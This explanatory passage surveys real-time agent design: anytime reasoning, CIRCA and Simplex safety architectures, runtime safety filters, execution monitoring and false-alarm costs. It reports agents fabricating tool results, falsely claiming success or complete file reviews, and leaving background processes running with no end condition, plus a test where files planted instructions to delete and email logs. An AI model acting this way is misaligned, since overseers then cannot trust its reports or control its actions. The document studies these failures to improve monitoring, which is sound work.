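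A cap on rounds won't necessarily stop what an agent has already started. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents with access to email, Discord and a file system fell into long conversations that consumed resources, and readily responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no end condition. Such a process can keep running after the agent has finished, so it needs its own time limit.

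An agent can also waste its budget without repeating any action. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning models tended to rely on imagined outcomes when they could have acted and observed the real ones. While the model reasons, it receives no new information, and its last observation may go out of date.

### A world that does not wait

Most tests of language-model agents hide this problem because they stop the clock while the model thinks. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced Real-Time Reasoning Gym, three games that advance at a fixed rate whether or not the agent has chosen a move. In Freeway, the agent crosses lanes of traffic. In Snake, it collects apples that soon disappear, while avoiding walls and its own growing body. In Overcooked, it makes soup with a scripted partner. If no move is ready, the game keeps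 the agent going in the same direction or, in Overcooked, leaves it standing still.

Wen and colleagues measured time in tokens so that results wouldn't depend on hardware. Each step of a game lasted from 32,000 tokens at low time pressure to 4,000 at high pressure. At the speed they measured for DeepSeek's models, an agent had about three minutes per move even at high pressure.

The study compared three designs. The reactive agent used DeepSeek V3, a model without extended reasoning, to choose one move per step. The planning agent used DeepSeek R1, which could reason across several steps before returning a series of moves. AgileThinker ran both models in parallel. R1 reasoned about a fixed snapshot of the game, and towards the end of each step V3 chose a move using the current state and R1's unfinished reasoning.

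As the time per step shrank, the planning agent's average score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58. The reactive agent's score stayed at 0.39 because it always answered in time. The table shows the scores for each game at medium difficulty, averaged over 32 runs per setting.

| Game | Reactive, any pressure | Planning, low pressure | Planning, high pressure | AgileThinker, low pressure | AgileThinker, high pressure |
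|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Snake | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Overcooked | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

One game of Snake shows how the two simpler designs fail. The reactive agent went for the nearest apple and trapped itself three steps later. The planning agent worked out that this apple was a trap, but it was still reasoning about the position from two steps earlier, so the snake kept moving in its default direction. AgileThinker used the warning in R1's unfinished reasoning and steered towards a safer apple.

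The reactive agent's average score fell the most on harder games. With 8,000 tokens per step, it dropped from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, while AgileThinker's dropped from 0.88 to 0.50. R1 scored 0.01 when it ran alone and was cut off at the end of each step, because the interrupted reasoning usually contained no usable move. R1's reasoning is therefore not an anytime algorithm by Dean and Boddy's definition. AgileThinker makes it more like one by having V3 turn whatever reasoning R1 has produced into a move.

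AgileThinker still beat both single-model agents when its two models took turns on the same hardware, scoring 0.72, 0.58 and 0.85 on the three games, so its advantage doesn't come simply from using twice as much computing power. It also beat them in a real-time test with six minutes per step. But the reactive agent did better on Snake at high time pressure. With the newer DeepSeek V3.2 on hard games, the reactive agent also did better on Freeway and Overcooked at the highest pressure. Unfinished reasoning may be of little use when time is short enough.

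AgileThinker needs access to a model's reasoning as it is generated, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not provide. Wen and colleagues therefore tested a reduced version with Gemini 2.5 Flash on Freeway, in which the reactive model received only the planner's final answer. Under high time pressure, this version scored 0.26, compared with 0.12 for the reactive model alone and 0.05 for the planner alone.

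### Training a model against the clock

AgileThinker's designers fix how much of each step goes to reasoning and how much to acting. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, argue that the agent should make this choice itself, since an agent about to be hit by a car needs to move at once, while one in a safe lane can afford to think. In November 2026 they reported training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do so by reinforcement learning on Snake and Frogger, another game about crossing a road. They used three techniques:

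- **Real-time practice.** The game continues during training while the model reasons, so the model loses reward if it takes too long.
- **Observations during reasoning.** Each new state of the game goes into the model's context as soon as it occurs. Without this, the model receives an update only after it acts and may spend a long time reasoning about a position that no longer exists.
- **Gradually rising pressure.** Training starts with 1,600 tokens per step and shortens the step on a fixed schedule until it reaches the target.

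Schneider and colleagues measured what each technique contributed by adding the techniques one at a time to a model trained with the clock stopped. The table shows the share of the possible reward earned in Snake, on the kinds of task used in training and on a new one.

| Training | Familiar tasks: 200 tokens per step | 100 | 50 | New task: 200 tokens per step | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
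| Clock stopped | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + real-time practice | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| + observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + gradually rising pressure | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Real-time practice improved results most at nearly every speed. Observations during reasoning helped most at 200 tokens per step, perhaps because a model that has to answer within 50 tokens has little time to use an update. Raising the time pressure gradually helped most on familiar tasks at the two faster speeds.

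The researchers also distinguished games lost through a bad move from games lost while the model was still reasoning. On the new Frogger task at 50 tokens per step, the model trained with the clock stopped never chose a fatal move, but it lost every game by acting too late. A model trained to answer within a fixed token limit was never late, but it lost 76% of its games through bad moves. The model with all three techniques won 69%, lost 19% by being late and lost 12% through bad moves. At 400 tokens per step, the model with the fixed limit won 97% of its games and the model with all three techniques won 95%.

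AgileThinker averaged only 18% of the possible reward on new tasks in these tests. Its steps lasted at most 400 tokens, a tenth the length of the shortest steps in Wen and colleagues' experiments, and both of its parts relied on a small model trained on tasks that paused while it was thinking. The result therefore doesn't show how AgileThinker would compare on slower tasks with larger models.

Both studies used simple games, and neither tested the strongest models. Stronger models may need fewer tokens to find a good move, but neither study shows whether they would be better at judging when to stop thinking. Raising time pressure gradually requires control over how fast the world changes, which is possible in a simulator but not on a road. Training can make late reactions rarer, but it can't guarantee a response within a fixed time.

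## Guaranteeing a safe reaction while planning continues

An agent can respond in time even if nobody knows how long its planning will take, provided the response doesn't depend on the plan. Designers achieve this by dividing the agent into a slow part that plans without a deadline and a fast part that runs a few prepared reactions with known run times.

Suppose a download fills the disk by at most one percentage point a minute. Once the disk is 94% full, at least six minutes remain before other programs fail to write. A short script that checks the disk every five minutes, and pauses the download if the disk is more than 94% full, will act in time however long the planner spends choosing files to remove.

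CIRCA, the Cooperative Intelligent Real-time Control Architecture, builds such reactions automatically and proves that they will be fast enough. In *World modeling for the dynamic construction of real-time control plans*, Musliner, Durfee and Shin (1995) tried it on a simulated robot arm that packs parts from a conveyor belt into a box. If the arm leaves a part at the end of the belt, the next part pushes it off, which counts as a catastrophe because parts may be explosive. An emergency light can also come on at any moment, and the arm then has 30 seconds to press a button.

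### From hazards to a schedule

CIRCA prepares the reactions in five steps:

1. A person describes the events that can happen at any moment, the processes that end in failure if the agent does nothing, and the shortest time each process can take. For the emergency light, this minimum delay is 30 seconds.
2. The planner searches forward from the possible starting states. Where it finds a process leading to failure, it chooses an action that will forestall the failure. If none is fast enough, it backtracks and changes an earlier choice.
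3. The planner turns each chosen action into a test-action pair, which checks whether the action is needed and then carries it out. It adds up the longest time that the test and the action can take. One pair needs up to 0.2 seconds to detect a rectangular part in the gripper and 2.5 seconds to place it in the box.
4. A scheduler arranges the pairs in a repeating loop that runs each of them often enough.
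5. A separate processor runs the loop and does nothing else, while the planner works on the next one.

The planner needn't examine every state, because each action it chooses makes some states unreachable. In one version of the packing job, it examined 330 of more than 5,100 states, and the finished loop kept the system within 158 states.

A loop must keep the agent safe until the planner finishes the next plan, so the agent needs some way to stall. The arm can stack unfamiliar parts on a table until the planner has worked out how to pack them, and stop the conveyor if the table fills up. The processor switches to a new loop only in a state that the new loop can handle.

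### A hazard that becomes fatal after 500 milliseconds

Suppose a hazard becomes fatal 500 milliseconds after it appears, and the test and reaction together take at most 40. Running the pair every 500 milliseconds is too slow. In the worst case, the hazard appears just after a test has read the sensors, so that test misses it. The next one starts a full period later, and the reaction takes effect up to 40 milliseconds after that. If *P* is the period, *w* the worst-case run time and *d* the minimum delay, the reaction is in time if

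P + w < d.

Here *P* must be less than 460 milliseconds. With a period of 450 milliseconds, the reaction finishes at most 490 milliseconds after the hazard appears, but with a period of 480 it could finish as late as 520 milliseconds after, which is too late.

The processor runs one pair at a time without interruption, so other reactions can delay this one. Suppose the agent needs three:

| Reaction | Worst-case run time | Minimum delay before failure | Period must be less than |
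|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 ms | 500 ms | 460 ms |
| B | 200 ms | 1,000 ms | 800 ms |
| C | 300 ms | 1,000 ms | 700 ms |

Running A, B and C in turn starts A only every 540 milliseconds, which is not often enough. The loop A, B, A, C takes 580 milliseconds but starts A at least every 340 milliseconds, so all three reactions meet their limits. If C took 430 milliseconds, no loop would work, because running C between two runs of A would put their starts at least 470 milliseconds apart.

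Some hazards take several actions in a row to avoid. If the light comes on while the arm is carrying a part, the arm must halt, put the part on the table and press the button. The periods and run times of all three pairs must then add up to less than 30 seconds.

The schedule reserves time for every reaction in every cycle, though they are rarely all needed. When a test finds no hazard, the processor can use the time reserved for the corresponding action to run optional reactions, which are not guaranteed.

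### When the reactions do not fit

If the scheduler can't find a loop that works, the planner has to give something up. *Automating the Design of Real-Time Reactive Systems* (Musliner, Shin and Durfee, 1994) tested two ways of doing this.

CIRCA can withdraw a guarantee. When parts and emergencies arrived too often for it to guarantee responses to both, it kept the guarantee for emergencies and picked up parts only when it had time. As arrivals became more frequent, the arm dropped more parts.

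It can also use a faster but cruder action. Placing a part precisely takes 4 seconds and placing it roughly takes 2.5, so the rough method lets it handle more frequent arrivals. But rough placement needs an inch of clearance around each part. Over 100 simulated trials, average packing density fell from 70% to 59%, and the average number of parts in a box fell from 45 to 26.

Another option is to change the problem, for example by slowing the conveyor. In each case, CIRCA identifies the shortage before it runs the loop. An agent that just reacts as fast as it can may reveal the same shortage only when it misses a deadline.

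### A verified controller at the edge of a safe region

CIRCA's method suits hazards that a designer can describe with a limited number of separate states. For continuous motion, such as flying or driving, engineers can verify one simple baseline controller and keep it ready to take over. Crenshaw (2008) traces this design, the Simplex architecture, to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. An advanced controller, which may be too complex to verify, normally has control. A decision module checks the system at regular intervals and hands control to the baseline controller when necessary.

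The handover has to happen well before harm occurs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time. A state is recoverable only if the baseline controller can take over there and keep the system safe from then on.

Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, give an exact condition for switching in time. If the decision module checks the system every Δt seconds, the advanced controller may keep control only if both of these hold:

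- The system can't reach an unsafe state within the next Δt seconds.
- Every state it could be in after Δt seconds is recoverable.

At each check, the baseline controller takes over immediately unless the system will stay safe until the next check and still be recoverable then. If the system starts in a recoverable state, this rule keeps it safe, because whenever the baseline controller takes over, it does so from a recoverable state.

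Suppose a robot has a top speed of 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs one metre to stop. If the module checks every half second, the robot can travel another metre between checks, so it must start braking if a check finds it less than two metres from an obstacle. With ten checks a second, 1.2 metres is enough. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this common method, which calculates the margin from the fastest possible change in the state and the time between checks. As in CIRCA, less frequent checks leave less time to react.

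Returning control too early can also cause trouble. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a minimum waiting time to ensure that the system first stabilises under the baseline controller.

Simplex is one kind of safety filter, a mechanism that checks proposed actions and replaces or adjusts those that would make the system unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue by such a filter in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The aircraft's automatic ground-collision system levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The filter would work the same way if the main controller were a planning agent instead of a person.

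A filter can also make an agent too cautious to be useful. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2024) point out in *The Safety Filter* that a robot in a static environment can avoid every collision by never moving. Some early self-driving cars took the off-ramp after failing to find a safe gap in moderate traffic. Engineers therefore look for the largest region in which they can guarantee safety, which is harder than finding a small one.

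The check can run late if it requires much computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that verify each proposed command sequence during operation and fall back on a stored safe sequence if verification times out.

CIRCA can plan new reactions for each stage of a job, whereas a Simplex designer has to supply a baseline controller that works throughout. In return, the designer can replace the advanced controller without repeating the safety proof.

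### Acting before the plan is complete

Safe reactions protect the agent while it plans, but they don't ensure it finishes its job on time. To meet the job's deadline, the planner must allow for its own planning time as well as the time needed to carry out the plan.

Suppose the disk agent has an hour to free some space. Loading a tape takes five minutes, and archiving and deleting the chosen folders takes forty, which leaves fifteen minutes for planning. If the agent expects to need a tape whatever it decides, it can load one while it plans. That gives it twenty minutes to plan.

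The risk is that the finished plan will need a different tape. If the agent discovers this after twenty minutes, and needs five to unload the old tape and five to load the new one, it will finish ten minutes late. If it had waited for the plan before loading a tape, it would have been only five minutes late. Deleting a file early is worse, because the rest of the plan may depend on it, and waiting longer won't bring it back. It is safer to begin with actions that every plan under consideration needs, or that the agent can undo without missing the deadline.

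CIRCA avoids most of this risk by breaking a job into stages with no hard deadlines between them, so the agent can wait safely after each stage until the next plan is ready. If a less critical goal is urgent, the planner can also stop early and use the best acceptable plan it has found, like an anytime algorithm. *Deliberation Scheduling Strategies for Adaptive Mission Planning in Real-Time Environments* (Musliner, Goldman and Krebsbach, 2003) treats planning time as something to schedule in a later version of CIRCA intended for hazardous missions.

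### What the guarantees assume

CIRCA's proof covers only the hazards in its model, and it doesn't hold if a hazard develops faster than the model allows or an action doesn't work. No reaction can help if an event causes failure instantly. The sensors must also show that an action will still be safe when it takes effect. In an example from Musliner and colleagues, a system checks that a building is empty before demolishing it, but someone could walk in between the check and the explosion. Placing the sensors several metres from the doors solves this, because anyone approaching then triggers them early enough.

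The hardware and operating system must keep to the schedule too. CIRCA's prototype ran its reactions under UNIX, which couldn't strictly enforce their timing, so the experiments tested the planning method more than the real-time guarantee. Simplex also depends on the operating system. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that Simplex protects against faults in the advanced controller, but not against an operating-system fault that crashes the baseline controller or the decision module.

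Musliner and colleagues argue that such guarantees are still worth having. Similarly, an error-correcting code is clearly better for vital data than sending the message once without one, even though it repairs only the kinds of error its designers knew about. This is a good argument for proving what one can about known hazards, but it gives no estimate of how many hazards the model omits.

### Safety filters for language-model agents

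The nearest equivalent for language-model agents limits the risk of harm over a number of tool calls instead of a period of time. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates*, built a filter that allows only certain types of call in each state. A person describes the state with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files, and lists the possible results of each call. The method then uses logs of earlier runs to estimate how likely each result is.

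Let V_k(s) be an upper bound on the probability of irreversible harm within the next *k* calls from state *s*. It is 1 if the harm has already occurred and 0 if the agent has halted. Otherwise V₀(s) = 0, and for k ≥ 1

V_k(s) = max over a and q of Σ q(s′) V_{k−1}(s′),

where *a* ranges over the permitted calls, *q* over the probabilities that the logs can't rule out for that call, and the sum over the possible next states s′. The filter forbids calls until the bound for the whole task falls below a chosen limit. If the logs contain too few examples of a call, the method assumes the worst of its possible results. A simpler filter that treated the estimates from the logs as exact reported zero risk, but an adversarial agent caused harm behind it in every trial.

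Baheri and Wei tested their filter in a simulated file system with a scripted agent and three small Qwen2.5 models, each run at two temperature settings. In about a quarter of the runs, a file contained hidden instructions to delete and email important logs. Without the filter, the agents caused harm in 0% to 84.7% of runs, depending on the agent. With it, they caused none in 1,050 runs. The largest model completed 55.3% of its tasks at the lower temperature setting, with or without the filter.

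The proof assumes that the chosen facts include everything that affects what happens next, and that the agent can always halt safely. Halting is a reasonable default for an agent about to delete a file, but it won't stop a download from filling the disk. The limit also restricts only the number of calls, not how long they take.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, studied cases in which stopping isn't safe. They trained a small language model, ReGuard, to predict when an agent's action would lead to failure and to choose a safer one. In simulated driving, ReGuard's own choices led to failure in 18.8% of runs. The failure rate was 13.2% for a filter with access to the car's exact state and 59.4% for GPT-5 set to reason as little as possible. ReGuard often overestimated its ability to recover. It had flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which its recovery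 attempt failed.

Pandya and colleagues also tested a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash. Pairing it with a separately trained recovery policy barely improved the success rate, because the monitor often raised the alarm when a crash was already unavoidable. It needed to detect the last point at which the car could still stop.

Neither study guarantees a reaction within a fixed time, and nobody appears to have demonstrated such a guarantee for a language-model agent. AgileThinker also pairs a slow planner with a fast part, but the fast part is another language model whose moves have not been proven safe. A language model could replace CIRCA's planner, which has no deadline. The reactions would still need to be ordinary programs with known worst-case run times, so they could not call an online service that may take any length of time to answer.

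## Noticing that a plan has gone wrong

Every reaction in CIRCA's loop first tests for one foreseen hazard. A plan can also stop working without any hazard, for example if a colleague moves the folder the disk agent was about to archive. To detect this, a monitor has to compare the world with what the plan needs.

Comparing everything the agent predicted with everything it observes would produce far too many alarms. As Fritz (2005), in *Execution Monitoring*, points out, most unexpected events in real environments have nothing to do with the agent's task. Three narrower questions are more useful:

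- Do the preconditions of the next action hold?
- Do all the conditions hold that the remaining steps rely on and won't create for themselves?
- Has the agent reached the goal?

An agent that asks only the first question detects some failures late. *RVPLAN* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2022) generates monitors automatically from the preconditions in an action model. In its example, a rover crosses a grid in five steps to inspect two tanks, and may enter a cell only if the radiation there is not high. Suppose that, after the first step, high radiation appears in the cell the rover will enter on the fourth. A monitor that checks only the next action's preconditions will miss this until the rover is about to enter that cell. Asking the second question reveals the problem at once, while the rover can still choose another route.

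### The triangle table

PLANEX, the program that carried out plans for the Stanford robot Shakey, answered all three questions with one table. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, call it a triangle table. It has a row for each action and one for the goal. The first column lists statements that were true at the start, and each later column lists statements that one action adds. This is the table for the disk agent's careful plan, showing only the statements that each row needs:

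| Row | True at the start | Added by load-tape | Added by archive | Added by delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. load-tape | DriveEmpty | | | |
| 2. archive(papers) | OnDisk(papers) | TapeLoaded | | |
| 3. delete(papers) | OnDisk(papers) | | OnTape(papers) | |
| 4. Goal | | | | Below90 |

The *kernel* of a row contains the statements in that row and the rows below it, except those that the remaining actions will add. If all the statements in the kernel hold, the agent can start from that row and reach the goal, provided its actions have their predicted effects. Before every action, PLANEX looks for the highest-numbered kernel that holds, starting with the goal and working backwards.

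| Kernel | What must hold now | What PLANEX does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Below90 | Stops, because the agent has reached the goal |
| 3 | OnDisk(papers), OnTape(papers) | Deletes the folder |
| 2 | OnDisk(papers), TapeLoaded | Archives the folder |
| 1 | OnDisk(papers), DriveEmpty | Loads the tape |

At the start only kernel 1 holds, so PLANEX loads the tape. If somebody takes the tape out before the agent archives the folder, kernel 1 holds again and PLANEX reloads it. If somebody takes it out afterwards, kernel 3 still holds and PLANEX carries on, because deletion doesn't need a loaded tape. If another user frees enough space, kernel 4 holds and the agent stops with the papers still on disk. If a colleague moves the folder while the disk is still too full, no kernel holds and the agent needs a new plan.

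The original delete action requires only OnDisk(papers). OnTape(papers) is in row 3 because Weld and Etzioni's constraint made it a condition of the deletion. Without that entry, kernel 3 would hold from the start, and PLANEX would skip the archive step and delete the only copy. A monitor that skips unnecessary steps must therefore account for the constraints as well as the goal, or it will also skip steps that serve only as precautions.

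*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes a scenario in which Shakey has to push three boxes together. The robot bumps into a box missing from its model, so PLANEX repeats the movement by another route. PLANEX then finds two of the boxes already together and skips a push. When a door turns out to be closed, no kernel holds, and PLANEX calls the planner to find another way round.

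Each test required a theorem prover, so Fikes designed the search to test each entry at most once. In the disk example, finding that OnDisk(papers) is false rules out the first three kernels at once.

Fritz notes that PLANEX can loop forever if an action never has its modeled effect, because the same kernel keeps holding. PLANEX also tests kernels against the agent's own record of the world, which can be wrong. If the tape holds only half the folder but the record contains OnTape(papers), kernel 3 holds and PLANEX deletes the papers.

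### Failures that block nothing

The half-written tape is a latent failure. Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *SIMMER*, measured how often such failures occur in plans by language models. Six models each wrote complete plans for 100 cooking tasks, and a program carried them out in a simulated kitchen with 77 kinds of action and 262 objects. It sorted the errors as follows:

- An immediate failure violates a precondition, as when the robot tries to chop without holding a knife.
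- A latent failure violates none and shows only later. A cake without baking powder goes into the oven normally but doesn't rise.
- An irreversible failure is a latent failure that no later action can repair. If the robot slices raw chicken and then prepares salad on the same unwashed board, washing the board afterwards won't save the salad. Forgetting to salt a soup is latent but reversible.

The program checked preconditions at each step and tracked hidden changes such as contamination. At the end, it searched the kitchen for problems the plan had left behind, including appliances still switched on. The table gives the percentage of plans with each type of failure. The last column shows the results when the model was prompted to predict the effects of each action and check for hazards before committing to it.

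| Model | Any failure | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible | Latent, with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 24% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83% | 66% | 32% | 20% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 85% | 29% | 28% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99% | 52% | 45% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99% | 96% | 48% | 36% | 35% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 99% | 46% | 34% | 37% |

The immediate failures are partly due to the simulator's strict rules. The robot can hold only one object, and models often tried to make it pick up a second. Newer models would probably do better.

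In a further test, GPT-5.4's ordinary plans averaged 1.75 immediate and 1.11 latent failures. When the model chose one action at a time and saw the result, immediate failures fell to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose to 1.98. Lu and colleagues explain that this feedback contains no sign of latent failures, and that the extra actions the model takes to fix other problems create more chances for them.

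Predicting effects and checking for hazards together reduced latent failures to 0.34. Tracking the state without hazard checks left them at 1.13, while hazard checks alone halved them to 0.55. So tracking the state wasn't enough, and the model had to check for hazards specifically. The simulator has the same limitation, because it counts only the hazards its designers described.

### Missed errors and false reports of success

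Software tools often fail without an error message. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested 15 public research services and found that 11 returned a normal-looking answer to at least one request with a plausible mistake, for instance by ignoring a misnamed filter. An agent requesting only human genes could receive genes from every species. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (2026) found 91 such faults in ToolUniverse, a collection of tools for scientific work. The underlying services caused 52 of them, and the code connecting those services to agents caused 25.

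*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found in 1,920 trials that agents' ability to detect a fault depended on whether it produced an explicit error. Models trained to reason at length took more actions than their ordinary counterparts but detected fewer faults and recovered no more often overall.

Missing information can also lead agents to make things up. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents recovered correctly in 19–68% of runs with a faulty tool and confidently invented a result in 6–26%. They invented results most often, in up to 38% of runs, when the tool returned only part of the data. When the tool returned an outright refusal, agents more often admitted failure.

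Even a warning may not help unless the agent is allowed not to answer. In the tests of research services, a short prompt allowing the answer "cannot be determined" cut the rate of wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. When a quarter of calls were faulty, the agent with the full safeguard answered 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong. Without a safeguard, the error rate was 24.6%.

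An agent's final report is not a reliable sign that it reached its goal. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed customer-service runs from τ²-bench. Agents claimed success in 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail ones. Across all tasks, the rate by model ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action must have worked instead of checking.

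In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, agents claimed success in only 3% of failures. This is consistent with outside checks discouraging false claims, but the evidence comes from a single set of tasks with 15 false claims.

Newer models have the same problem on long jobs. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files small enough to fit in their context. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed the review was complete or didn't mention the gap. This rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, while agents that opened every file missed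 32.4%.

Smyth and colleagues designed their tasks to make thorough review demanding, so these rates don't apply to all work. Requiring agents to delegate to other agents increased the number of complete reviews, but it did not make agents more honest in reporting the incomplete ones.

In Advani's tests, language models were poor judges of whether a run had succeeded. The best judge scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even though it read the record of the run. Judges gave too much credit to confident closing messages. A simple classifier trained on the words in the transcripts scored 0.83. When each method could flag 10% of runs for human review, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the judge caught 13%, but half of the classifier's flags were wrong. Reading the database directly avoids these errors when the goal is something the database records.

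### Deviations that do not end the mission

Most of these benchmarks count failed tasks or planted faults, but things can also go wrong without ruining the job. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* (2026), Thierauf and Scheutz analysed reports from 445 deployments of Sentry, an underwater research vehicle that typically dives for 12 to 24 hours. Something departed from the plan in 192 deployments (43.1%), but only 24 (5.4%) ended in mission failure.

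On one dive, drag from an externally mounted sensor made Sentry wander off its survey lines at speeds above 0.6 metres per second, but the vehicle still covered all the planned depths. A monitor that aborted after any departure from the plan could have cancelled 168 missions that succeeded, seven for every one that failed. Many of those missions succeeded because the vehicle or its operators responded to the problem, so the deviations were still worth detecting.

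Thierauf and Scheutz describe three kinds of failure effects. Abortive effects end the mission, deviative effects change the vehicle's behaviour, and degradative effects cause no visible change at first but may do so later. For example, a badly tuned controller that slowly wears out a motor has a degradative effect. Hardware, software, the environment and people all caused failures, and none caused a majority, so a monitor for hardware alone would miss many of them.

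Two language models classified the reports, and people settled the cases where the models disagreed. The reports contain only what the operators noticed. A dive with a latent failure that nobody discovered would count as problem-free, so the 43.1% is probably an underestimate.

### False alarms add up

A monitor that is wrong on 2% of steps sounds accurate. But if its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a sound run of 100 steps is

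1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Suppose 50 runs in 1,000 go wrong, and the monitor catches all of them. It also raises an alarm in about 824 of the 950 sound runs, so only about 6% of the runs with an alarm have gone wrong. People will soon learn to ignore the alarms. To keep false alarms to 5% of 100-step runs, the monitor could raise one on only about one step in 2,000. If false alarms cluster in the same runs, fewer runs are affected, but designers would have to measure whether they do.

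*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm rate as the chance of any alarm during a safe run. General-purpose models do badly on this kind of measure. In *AgentForesight* (2026), GPT-4.1 raised false alarms in 85.8% of safe runs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 43.2%. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the job raised them in 2.37%, but it identified the faulty step in only 59.5% of the unsafe runs.

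Designers can also set the alarm threshold for the run as a whole. *E-valuator* (2025) does this with a statistical test that accumulates evidence from a verifier's scores at each step. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses a running total to detect slow drift. If xₜ measures how unusual step *t* is and *k* is an allowance for normal variation, the usual form of this total is

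Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k).

Suppose *k* is 1.2 and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 3. Ten consecutive steps that each score 1.5 add 0.3 each and trigger the alarm, even though no single step looks alarming. The method takes far less compute than calling a language model at every step, but it detects unusual behaviour, which isn't always a failure.

### Out of date but still safe

Many false alarms come from treating any change as a reason to stop. For agents that share a memory, Khan's remedy was to check, just before writing, whether anything the agent had read had changed. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) shows how much legitimate work such a check can block.

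In one example, an agent plans to release a data snapshot that has passed validation. Before it acts, someone updates an audit field, which changes the record's version number but leaves the snapshot safe to release. If validation had failed instead, the version number would also have changed, but the release would have been unsafe. A check on the version number cannot distinguish the two cases.

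The researchers tested three guards on 16 infrastructure operations in a PostgreSQL database. None allowed an unsafe write when the danger was among the conditions declared in advance, but they differed greatly in how much safe work they stopped.

| The guard blocks the action if | Harmless changes that led to a block | Attempts completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
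| The record that the agent read has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| A declared condition of the action no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% |

The researchers chose the mix of changes, so an ordinary database would give different percentages. The guard that tests conditions also depends on a complete list. It let through all five hazards that the list left out, such as deleting a file that another job had just started to use. The other two guards blocked three of the five, because in those cases the change altered the record itself, but missed the two that were recorded elsewhere in the database.

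The timing of the check matters as much as its content. When another user's change fell between a separate check and the write, 45.5% of attempts caused harm, the same as with no check. The database therefore has to test the condition and make the change in one operation. The software around the model should also record version numbers itself. When the check relied on the number the model supplied, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, mostly because some of the small models copied it wrongly.

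### Which conditions repay a check

In Zheng and colleagues' database, testing a condition typically took 0.19 milliseconds, so there was little reason to skip it. But a call to a language-model judge took about four seconds in Advani's study, and reading back a tape can take minutes. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that monitoring can cost as much as running the agent. It recommends basing the amount of monitoring on the stakes of an action, whether anyone can reverse it, and how much freedom the agent has.

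A rough calculation makes this more precise. Let *p* be the chance that a condition has failed, *d* the chance that the check detects it, and *L* the loss that detection would prevent. Let *c* be the cost of the check, *f* its false-alarm rate and *A* the cost of a false alarm. The check is worth making if

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × A.

Suppose an agent archives a folder of papers to tape and then deletes the folder. If one archive in a thousand is incomplete and replacing the papers would take 200 hours, reliably comparing the tape with the folder before deletion saves an average of 12 minutes, so the comparison is worth making if it takes two minutes. Checking beforehand that the tape is in the drive saves almost nothing, because the archive command will return an error if it isn't. A judge that takes four seconds to check each step and raises false alarms 2% of the time adds an average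 of 16 seconds per step if each false alarm wastes ten minutes. On an ordinary step that also fails one time in a thousand but takes only five minutes to fix, even a perfect judge would save an average of only 0.3 seconds.

The conditions most worth checking are those that the remaining steps or the constraints depend on, that can fail without producing an error, and whose failure would have serious consequences if discovered later. The last chance to check them is just before an action that the agent can't undo. Conditions that neither the remaining steps nor the constraints depend on can usually wait, however much they have changed.

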